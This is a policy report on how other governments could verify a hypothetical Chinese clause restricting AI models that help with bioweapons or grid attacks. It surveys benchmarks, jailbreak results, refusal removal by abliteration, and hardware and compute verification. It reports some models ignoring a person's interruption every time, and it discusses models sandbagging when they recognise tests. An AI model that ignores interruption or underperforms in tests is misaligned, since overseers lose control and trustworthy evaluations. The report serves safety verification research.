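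A more serious problem for the clause is that PACEbench doesn't include anything like a power grid. The laboratory defines its red line for hacking as the ability to cause real-world destruction, and admitted in 2025 that existing benchmarks were not realistic enough to test for it. It recommended detailed simulations of critical infrastructure, with security experts making the final judgement. So it had a reasonable test for its yellow line but not for the harm that the clause forbids.

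#### Biological tests

The biological tests are from July 2025, and the February 2026 update did not change them. They measure practical troubleshooting, knowledge of dangerous biology, and tendency to refuse.

| Test | Task | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Find the error that would ruin a laboratory procedure | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini) |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right fix for a failed experiment | 79.0% | 76.9% (DeepSeek R1) |
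| WMDP-Biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) |
| SOSBench-Biology | Refuse 600 dangerous requests | – | 95.6% refused (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

All 18 models beat the expert baseline on WMDP-Biology, though that baseline comes from only two people working without outside help. Refusal rates varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% of the dangerous requests on SOSBench-Biology, and Qwen-2.5-72B refused only 1.3% of one set of openly harmful chemical questions.

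The laboratory set its yellow line for troubleshooting at the level of human experts, whose error rate averages 41.3% on the first two tests in the table. The best model, o4-mini, averaged about 45%, slightly short of the line. But the researchers had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models, and they thought a more determined tester might well have found that some had crossed the line.

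The yellow line for dangerous knowledge has a design flaw that matters for open-weight models. The laboratory averages a model's error rates on two knowledge tests with its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests, and a score below 55% triggers the warning. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested without its extended reasoning, answered 83% of the WMDP-Biology questions correctly, but its refusals raise its score to about 57%, so it does not trigger the warning. Counting refusals is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers. If an open-weight model had the same scores and someone removed its refusals, its score would drop to about 11%, even though its knowledge had not changed. A test for the clause should therefore report knowledge and refusals separately.

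High scores on these tests don't establish "substantial help" either. The laboratory points to earlier studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone, even though GPT-4, a model of that generation, could answer 60–75% of the WMDP questions. Those models were much weaker than today's, but a multiple-choice question still lists the right answer among the options, and someone trying to work out why an experiment failed has no such list.

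The laboratory says it ran no human uplift studies and had no access to more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. A tester under the clause would need both the studies and the question sets.

### The Beijing institute's 94 dimensions

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a broad safety benchmark. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 narrower dimensions, from privacy and hate speech to robots, laboratory science and existential risk. The researchers tested 22 models, 18 of which appear in the overall ranking. Most tests used both plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

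On ordinary harmful content, most models did well until the attacks began. The figures are the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-max | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33.1% |
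| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

DeepSeek had two entries, V3.2 and Speciale, a version of V3.2 that the company optimised for long reasoning. Speciale was far less safe than the original. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that optimising a model for one ability can weaken its safeguards. A pass for "DeepSeek-V3.2" would therefore be almost no evidence that Speciale is safe.

Every model did worse on scientific questions. Without jailbreaks, the average unsafe rate across biology, chemistry, pharmacy and four other fields was around 25%. With jailbreaks, it passed 50% for several models, while Claude models remained much more resistant. The benchmark also tests whether an agent stops when a person tells it to. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ignored the interruption every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored it 2% of the time.

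To cover so much, the benchmark relies heavily on question sets written by others, and some are a poor fit for the dimension they are meant to test. For human oversight, the researchers used GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions, so a high "violation rate" there may mostly reflect wrong answers. The interruption results also appear to contain a unit error. Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.5 have rates of 0.11% and 0.09%, while the other models have whole numbers such as 12 or 23, so the true figures are probably 11% and 9%.

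The Beijing and Shanghai researchers both used SOSBench, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Shanghai: dangerous biology requests not refused | Beijing: biology requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 67% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 15% |

The two teams used different methods, so the gap doesn't mean that either made a mistake. The Shanghai laboratory counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. The Beijing team added questions of its own and counted only answers that an automated judge classified as harmful, and a model can respond to a dangerous request without saying anything useful. But if an agreement set the limit at 20%, both models would fail in Shanghai and pass in Beijing. Even if both laboratories acted in good faith, a government that wanted a pass could choose the one with the more lenient method.

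### CnAISDA links the testers but does not test

CnAISDA, the association of Chinese AI safety institutions, would be the obvious place for a foreign government to ask about such differences. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the first foreign safety institutes gave them a model. Forming a coalition then spared the government from having to choose one of the rival institutions.

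CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under MIIT

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance isn't on the list, but it is connected to CnAISDA through Zeng Yi, a senior author of *ForesightSafety Bench*. CnAISDA's website lists him among its leaders, along with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

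The association's Chinese name uses the word for "network", which is a more accurate description. It is mainly a body for talking to foreigners, although many observers had expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models after the Communist Party called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety. In October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports it.

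It was still doing that job in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from the United States and Britain. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models and called for shared standards and reproducible evaluations (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). CnAISDA promised to continue research on evaluation, but its members would do the testing.

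Dealing with those members can be awkward for Americans. In March 2025 the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations. The listing doesn't prohibit ordinary conversation, but it is unclear which technical work it allows, so a cautious American researcher may avoid technical work with BAAI.

### Who could run the invented clause's tests

If the clause took effect tomorrow, the CAC would have three candidates.

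| | CAICT | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Beijing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological test | No published weapons results | Knowledge, troubleshooting and refusals | Harmful requests, with jailbreaks |
| Cyber test | Malicious requests to coding models | Simulated attacks by AI agents | Requests for help with hacking |
| Facilities | Large test sets and regular rounds | Isolated computer networks | Automated tests |
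| Models tested so far | Mainly those of participating or open-weight developers | Models already available | Models already available |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The Shanghai laboratory would be the best choice for a first screen. In 2026 it published its results about two weeks after it stopped adding models, so its automated tests could fit within even Beijing's two-month average filing time. CAICT could handle registration, records and contact with companies, and the Beijing institute could contribute its jailbreaks. A model that did badly on the screen would need a fuller examination.

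For biology, that means an uplift study, with virologists to design it and judge the results. None of the three institutions has published one. The Shanghai researchers could probably find partners at a university or a public health institute, but a trial with hundreds of volunteers would keep the developer waiting for months.

A cyber test needs less space but more secrecy. Engineers can simulate a power company's network on ordinary servers, but a realistic copy would show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. Utilities and the Ministry of State Security would give the best advice on which weaknesses matter, but their officials would then have good reason to object to showing the test to Americans.

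Access to models before release would be harder to arrange than either facility. Both research laboratories chose models that anyone could already use. Even the American government's evaluators assess Chinese models after release. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released it. By then, failing an assessment can't prevent an open-weight model from being distributed.

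A few developers might agree to outside testing voluntarily. In November 2026, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). But a company with a rival about to launch has a strong reason to postpone testing. The CAC could solve this by naming the Shanghai laboratory as its technical examiner and refusing a filing number until the laboratory had tested an unreleased copy of the model. The CAC's existing inspection powers might be enough for a public service in China, but probably not for a model that the developer only offers for download.

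## What another country can check from outside

Foreigners can examine open-weight models more easily than any other kind, and these are also the models the CAC has the most difficulty holding back. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, an American laboratory can download them and run whatever tests it wants without Beijing's permission. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is harder to examine, and if the developer keeps a model for its own use, foreigners may never learn that it exists.

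*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts checks by the access they need. Some need little or nothing from the country under suspicion, some need its permission, and some depend on special rules for advanced hardware. Most of the hardware checks are still proposals.

### Testing published models without Chinese help

An American official could start with the CAC's public register. If a Chinese company releases a chatbot without displaying a filing number, the official has reason to ask about it. But several kinds of model can lawfully stay off the register, and a filing number doesn't show that anyone tested the model for weapons risks. The register is mainly useful as a list of models to test.

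CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a government can learn this way. Z.ai published the model's parameters on 16 June 2026. CAISI's staff downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup, and finished on 8 July. CAISI published the report on 17 July, so the pause on publication that officials reportedly ordered in June had either ended or didn't apply to this assessment.

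The most demanding hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants. The table compares GLM-5.2 with another Chinese model and three American ones, which CAISI ran with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

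| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | – | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking-competition puzzles | 39.3% | 32% (estimate) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

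CAISI combined its test results using a statistical method from school exams. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about the same in hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

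The assessment also tested a claim by the developer, Z.ai, that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai couldn't have trained the model to pass. This is another reason to keep some of the clause's questions secret.

Other governments can repeat such work. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. If China reported results for either model, the US government could compare them with figures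 it already has.

#### What the safeguard tests showed

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required working attacks but didn't state a malicious purpose.

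The nonprofit SaferAI had a similar experience when it tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. A Chinese tester who used only openly malicious questions could still truthfully report that GLM-5.2 refuses most requests for help with cyberattacks.

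GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the part of the clause on hacking, but little about whether the model gives "substantial" help with a biological weapon.

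CAISI tried to get around the model's safeguards using only prompts. It warns that whoever hosts the model can remove its refusals, for instance by altering the parameters (a technique called abliteration), so the results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI had what it needed to make a version without refusals but didn't test one.

Foreign tests of this kind also come late. In August Z.ai said it would hold back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That was a responsible step, but outsiders had no parameters to test during the delay and had to take Z.ai's word for what it was doing. Even with early access, CAISI would have had to test GLM-5.3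 faster than GLM-5.2, which took it 22 days, to finish within those two weeks.

### Testing a service from outside

Outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's website or programming interface. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that such tests would miss any use that isn't public, such as a private hacking operation. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and give them a safer model. Testing how a model behaves also doesn't show how its developer trained it.

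American testers could reduce the risk of being recognized by using ordinary accounts in several countries and mixing dangerous questions with harmless ones. This would make cheating harder but slow the tests down. The company could also suspend accounts that asked about pathogens, and might have good reasons to do so.

A hosted model can differ from the published one even if nobody is cheating. The company may filter users' questions, add hidden instructions or run a cheaper, compressed copy. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to be serving that version to its customers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's interface might still give different results, especially on safeguards. A Chinese report that "GLM-5.2 passed" would be ambiguous unless it listed the version tested and the filters in use.

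The model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. TC260's 2026 framework acknowledges this problem, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. Testers who have the model's parameters can train it further on similar tasks to draw out hidden ability, but testers using a public service can do little more than disguise the test as ordinary work. A secure laboratory wouldn't solve the problem either, because the model could recognise a test there too.

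### Estimating computing capacity from a distance

When a company keeps a model secret, outsiders have no model to test, but they can look for the computers that might have trained it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, did this for one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Their method has five steps:

1. **Measure the cooling.** The type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images show how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had room for 286 megawatts. The researchers left out a zone with too few cooling towers for AI chips.
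2. **Check that the buildings are running.** Water vapour above a cooling tower is one sign. Another is a coloured "ghost" around a fan, which shows that the blades moved while the satellite took the picture. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. **Allow for empty racks.** The project's data page, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which leaves 170 megawatts in the running buildings.
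4. **Work out which chips are inside.** Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened suggest 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. **Convert them to a common unit.** The total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that the site could compute as fast as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. Such an estimate is good enough to compare two countries or notice a new site. Other countries would also have plenty of warning, because workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023 and the first building was not running until June 2025.

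But the estimate is far too rough to reveal a secret training run. Baker and colleagues count several thousand advanced chips running for several months as large-scale computing. A tenth of Horinger could do that without any visible change on the roof. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a chatbot, answering customers or forecasting the weather. A government could hide a whole site underground or spread the work over many small sites.

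Sales and production figures help set an upper limit on the computing power a secret programme could get from Huawei's chips. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A secret programme that relied on Huawei's chips would also have to compete with commercial customers for that output.

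Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts this capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and none of it would appear in pictures of China. But the countries where the servers are located could order cloud companies to record who rents them and for what, so Washington might find them easier to check than the computers in Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme of this kind.

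Intelligence agencies can fill some of the gaps by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders or breaking into networks. Harack and colleagues doubt that these methods could give a government reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute. A single well-placed source might still reveal that a company had faked a test.

### Comparing results and fingerprints

Foreigners could check some of the claims in a Chinese test report with modest help from China. The simplest method is to repeat the test. The Chinese laboratory would send its score and exact settings, and an American laboratory would run the same test on the published model.

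Test scores depend heavily on the settings used. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics questions, and without it the model's scores were 5–10% lower. Scores also vary by chance. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 has a margin of 0.9 percentage points, apparently a standard error. If a Chinese laboratory ran the same test with the same precision, the two scores should differ by less than about 2.5 points in 19 comparisons out of 20. A larger gap would justify asking Beijing about the difference, but not yet accusing it of wrongdoing.

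China could make a stronger promise by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the hash that the CAC's filings currently lack. It would work like this:

1. The Chinese laboratory calculates the hash of the file it is about to test.
2. It sends the hash to Washington before the release, which reveals nothing about the parameters.
3. The developer publishes the model.
4. Anyone can download the file, calculate its hash and compare the two.

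If the hashes match, the developer released the file that the laboratory says it tested. Harack and colleagues call such a hash a cryptographic commitment, because whoever sends it can't later swap the data without others noticing. The laboratory could commit to its test logs in the same way and reveal them only if a dispute arose. It would have to add a long random string to a very short message such as "passed" before hashing it. Otherwise, Washington could calculate the hashes of "passed" and "failed" and see which one matched.

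Comparing hashes is possible now and costs almost nothing. However, a compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the full version, so a developer that publishes both would have to register both. A match shows only that the Americans are testing the right file, not that the Chinese test was honest or difficult. The hash is much less useful for a closed model, because customers never receive a file to compare with it.

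### Testing a model before its release

To test a closed or unreleased model, American specialists would need access that no company gives lightly. The developer would worry that they might steal the parameters, and the specialists would worry that the developer might read their secret questions. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build, inspect and guard. Applied to the clause, a test there would have five steps:

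1. The developer sends both governments a hash of the model it intends to release.
2. It delivers an encrypted copy to the data centre, where the machines check that the copy matches the hash.
3. The American side loads its secret test questions. Both sides have already read the program that will run the test, so they know that it cannot copy out the model or the questions.
4. The machines run the test, and only the agreed result leaves the building.
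5. After the release, the governments check the hash again, if the developer publishes the parameters.

Limiting the result to a few words would protect the model very well. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, take up more than five trillion bits.

In the best capability tests, a skilled tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next, rather than following a fixed list of questions, and so learns more about the model than a single pass or fail would show. Baker and colleagues suggest isolating volunteer testers or, eventually, using AI testers whose memory the operators can wipe. China would also want to know that the secret American questions were fair. It could ask to inspect a random sample after the test, but those questions could not then be reused.

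The two studies differ on how soon the hardware could be ready. Some advanced chips already have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Harack and colleagues think this could allow a quick start. AISI has used such features in a pilot with the American developer Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to get past current versions, and note that Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in such products from Intel and AMD.

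Baker and colleagues have the stronger case about chips that stay in a Chinese company's data centre, where a government could attack them unobserved for months. The danger is smaller in a guarded building like the one they describe, where the verifying country supplies and runs the computers while the other side controls the doors, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. The two governments could build a small facility like this from ordinary equipment. No such facility exists, and they would first have to agree on whose chips to use.

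### Checking what data centres compute

A government that wanted to rule out secret models altogether would have to account for almost all the advanced chips in the other country. Baker and colleagues break this down into four claims that the inspectors would need to confirm:

- The chips did the work that their owner declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
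- The country has no hidden data centres.

A cheater needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as its checks on the least well-verified claim. The researchers propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the models, code and data they used | Limited versions exist, with serious security flaws |
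| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | They show whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | Unsolved technical problems; would need secure computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
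| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other country's consent | Governments already do this; reliability unclear |

Power meters can reveal undeclared computing. If a company declares a training run that needs 10,000 chips for 60 days, but the meters show all 10,000 working at full load for 90, then 300,000 chip-days are unexplained, enough for another run half the size. Inspectors could also rerun a random stretch of the declared training on their own computers and check whether they get roughly the same model.

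Even a 5% error could hide more than 5,000 chips at a site as large as Horinger, which has roughly 113,000. Greater precision might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean about 1.5 million sensors just for the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some external devices in several months of focused work. Overall, they think rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

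The personnel layers could start much sooner. In a whistleblower programme, employees would confidentially read their company's declarations and then regularly meet the inspectors in person. Developing a frontier model takes many people, so a secret is hard to keep. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and teams may shrink as AI does more of the engineering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including automated code reviews and sting operations, though most governments would find stings on their own soil hard to accept.

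*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, one of which contains up to a hundred policies. The invented clause could do without most of these policies because it covers only models that a developer releases. American officials don't need to know everything computed at Horinger to find out whether a published model helps people attack a power grid.

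They would need it if the two governments extended the clause to training or internal use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on agreements that limit the computing power used in training, as a stand-in for danger, because AI safety research is not yet mature enough to define dangerous development directly. Such a limit would avoid the argument over what "substantial help" means, but China would have to open its data centres.

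### Breaches of the invented clause and the checks that could reveal them

The table assumes that China has agreed to report each result, as the clause requires. The right-hand column lists any Chinese body that would have to help.

| Breach | Check that could reveal it | Chinese help needed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes an open-weight model without a test | Compare new models on sharing sites with the results China has reported | None |
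| A company opens a chatbot without a test | Compare new services with the CAC's register and the reported results | None |
| China reports a pass for an open-weight model that failed | Download the model, remove its refusals and repeat the test | None to repeat the test; the testing laboratory for its settings |
| China reports a pass for a closed model that failed | Test the public service, or test the model in a neutral data centre before release | None for the service; the CAC and the developer for the data centre |
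| A developer submits a safer model than the one it publishes | Compare the hashes of the two files | The CAC to require a hash; the testing laboratory to record it |
| A company serves customers a different model from the one it submitted | Repeat tests from ordinary accounts; later, check signed records from the chips | None for the tests; the CAC for the records |
| A company updates a model without a new test | Repeat the tests at intervals and look for sudden changes | None for the tests; the CAC for records of updates |
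| Officials make the test easier | Compare editions of the standard and samples of the secret questions | TC260 for the standard; CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the questions |
| A company keeps a dangerous model for internal use (a breach only of a wider clause) | Intelligence, whistleblowers, power meters and inspections | The CAC and MIIT, except for intelligence |
| The army keeps such a model (a breach only of a wider clause) | Intelligence | None of the civilian bodies could open a military site |

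Another country can check compliance with the clause for open-weight models, at least on hacking, where foreign laboratories already have suitable tests. It can only partly check compliance for closed models, because a careful company could treat testers differently from other customers. In biology, foreign testers would face the same shortage of good uplift studies as Chinese testers.

A breach would also be easier to prove from mismatched hashes than from a disputed test score. The only innocent explanation for a mismatch is that someone registered or published the wrong file, which the developer could quickly correct. If CAISI found that a Chinese model had failed a test and the Shanghai laboratory had reported a pass, each could blame the other's prompts, time limits or graders, and the two teams would have to run the test together to settle the dispute.

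## Arranging joint checks between Chinese and foreign testers

Chinese and American laboratories could settle a disputed result by running the test together, but only if their governments had agreed beforehand who could take part and what each team could see. The two governments have no such agreement. The easiest way to start would be for testers on both sides to examine the same open-weight model separately and compare results, since neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model. Testing closed models would require much closer cooperation.

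### Choosing a Chinese counterpart

Powerful officials in China's AI bureaucracy often lack the experience or the wish to work with foreigners, and the people best placed to work with Americans often have little influence. Sheehan still recommends the CAC and its subordinate bodies as the counterpart for talks on mandatory testing and technical standards. They could lead a working group while another agency led the delegation. The CAC is the only candidate that can keep a model off the Chinese market, so an arrangement without it would depend on the goodwill of Chinese companies.

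The CAC had a lot of contact with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter the Chinese market. As far as Sheehan knows, it has much less experience discussing regulation or technical questions with foreign officials. The World Internet Conference, which the CAC hosts, is one possible place to start. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from the conference proposed shared safety evaluation tools and testing platforms to support cross-border warnings. The report doesn't bind the CAC, but it suggests that people close to the regulator have thought about joint testing.

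Engineers at CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain to CAISI why two scores differ, but they couldn't promise that a developer would hand over a model or that the CAC would hold back its release.

CnAISDA could introduce Americans to most of the Chinese testers at once. Participants at its July 2026 workshop in Shanghai discussed mutual recognition of standards, and science officials from foreign embassies attended, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. But the association is a network with no known power over its members, so it could host talks but not carry out any resulting agreement.

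Who leads the delegation matters less than whether it includes people who test models. Sheehan suggests that the NDRC lead it or, failing that, the foreign ministry's arms control department, whose head coordinates the ministry's AI affairs. The September dialogue took place through a trade channel, according to Global Times, and trade officials don't supervise any of the Chinese testing bodies.

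*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch of this kind for the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024. It says Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society describes the American channel as staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials. Both accounts name the same American leaders, policy officials with technology portfolios, so they may differ mainly over who counts as an expert.

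Dividing the work among several Chinese bodies would probably work better than relying on one. The CAC could sign a document listing the models, the tests and the information that Chinese testers may share. The Shanghai laboratory could then run the tests while CAICT dealt with the developers. The engineers would have written permission to answer the American testers' questions, and the testers would know about it.

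### The same gap in Washington

Washington would also struggle to send people who have both expertise and authority. According to Asia Society, the gap between the two can stop cooperation even when both leaders want it. CAISI has the expertise, but it relies on developers to volunteer and can't block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his earlier work for Anthropic.

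The problem lies partly with the CAC's inexperience and partly with the American side. Asia Society adds that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community at international meetings.

Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, describes the same gap in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, but says most of the expertise is in companies, universities and specialised safety groups. If that is right, a meeting of government testers would still lack some of the people who understand the models best.

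The executive order of 2 June 2026 put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the classified benchmark for hacking ability. They had 60 days to develop it and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Bessent's Treasury therefore helps design the American test and leads the talks with China. That may make coordination easier, although Asia Society warns that the Treasury has little background in AI and that Bessent's staff is small.

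Another law firm, Pillsbury, points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under the hypothetical clause, the United States would have to give China a test result for every American frontier model, but it could obtain one only if the developer volunteered, and the score might then be classified. Congress could require developers to take part. The secrecy would need a different solution, such as a separate unclassified test that both countries could discuss.

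The news site Domino Theory also reports criticism of the American process because the administration has cut staff at agencies that would do the testing and the government will review only closed models. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why their companies should face a mandatory test when American companies can decline theirs.

Some of the best American testers also work where no Chinese colleague could join them. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. A less sensitive part of the laboratory system might be able to host visitors. The Sandia National Laboratories report *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring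 Center as an organiser of unofficial technical dialogues.

### Five forms of cooperation

The two governments could cooperate by anything from exchanging information to admitting inspectors. Closer cooperation would let testers verify more about a particular model, but it would also reveal more to a rival.

| Form | What it would prove | What it would expose | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
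| Exchange of methods | That both sides know how to test for a danger | Test designs, and which dangers each side worries about | Describe a strict method and use a lax one, or train models to pass the other side's tests |
| Parallel tests of one open model | Whether two laboratories get the same result from the same file | How skilled each laboratory is | Make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or propose only harmless models |
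| Mutual recognition of results | That a laboratory met agreed standards when the other side approved it | The laboratory's procedures and records | Send a model to the more lenient laboratory, or relax after approval |
| Joint testing | How a submitted model performed while both teams watched | The model's abilities and each team's techniques | Submit a tamer model, or one that underperforms when it recognises a test |
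| Third-party inspectorate | That an independent body checked the models it could reach | Company secrets, to an international staff | Leave models undeclared, or delay the inspectors |

Sheehan told a Brookings Institution event in October 2026 that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding reciprocal restraints, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sheehan's examples were tests for loss of control, tests of models that may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and the design of sandboxes, which are closed environments that confine a model during a test. Sandboxes would be a good first subject because a Chinese laboratory that learns to confine a model better makes Americans safer too, even if it offers nothing in return.

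Techniques for getting a model to perform at its best are harder to share, because they would also help a government's hackers. The two sides could discuss sample sizes, grading and containment for some time before turning to these techniques.

**Parallel tests** would produce results to compare. Each government could nominate one open-weight model from its own country, and both laboratories would run the same tests on both models. They would first check the hashes to confirm they had the same files. Each would then give a sealed copy of its results to a third party, which would open both at once so that neither laboratory could adjust its score to match or beat the other's.

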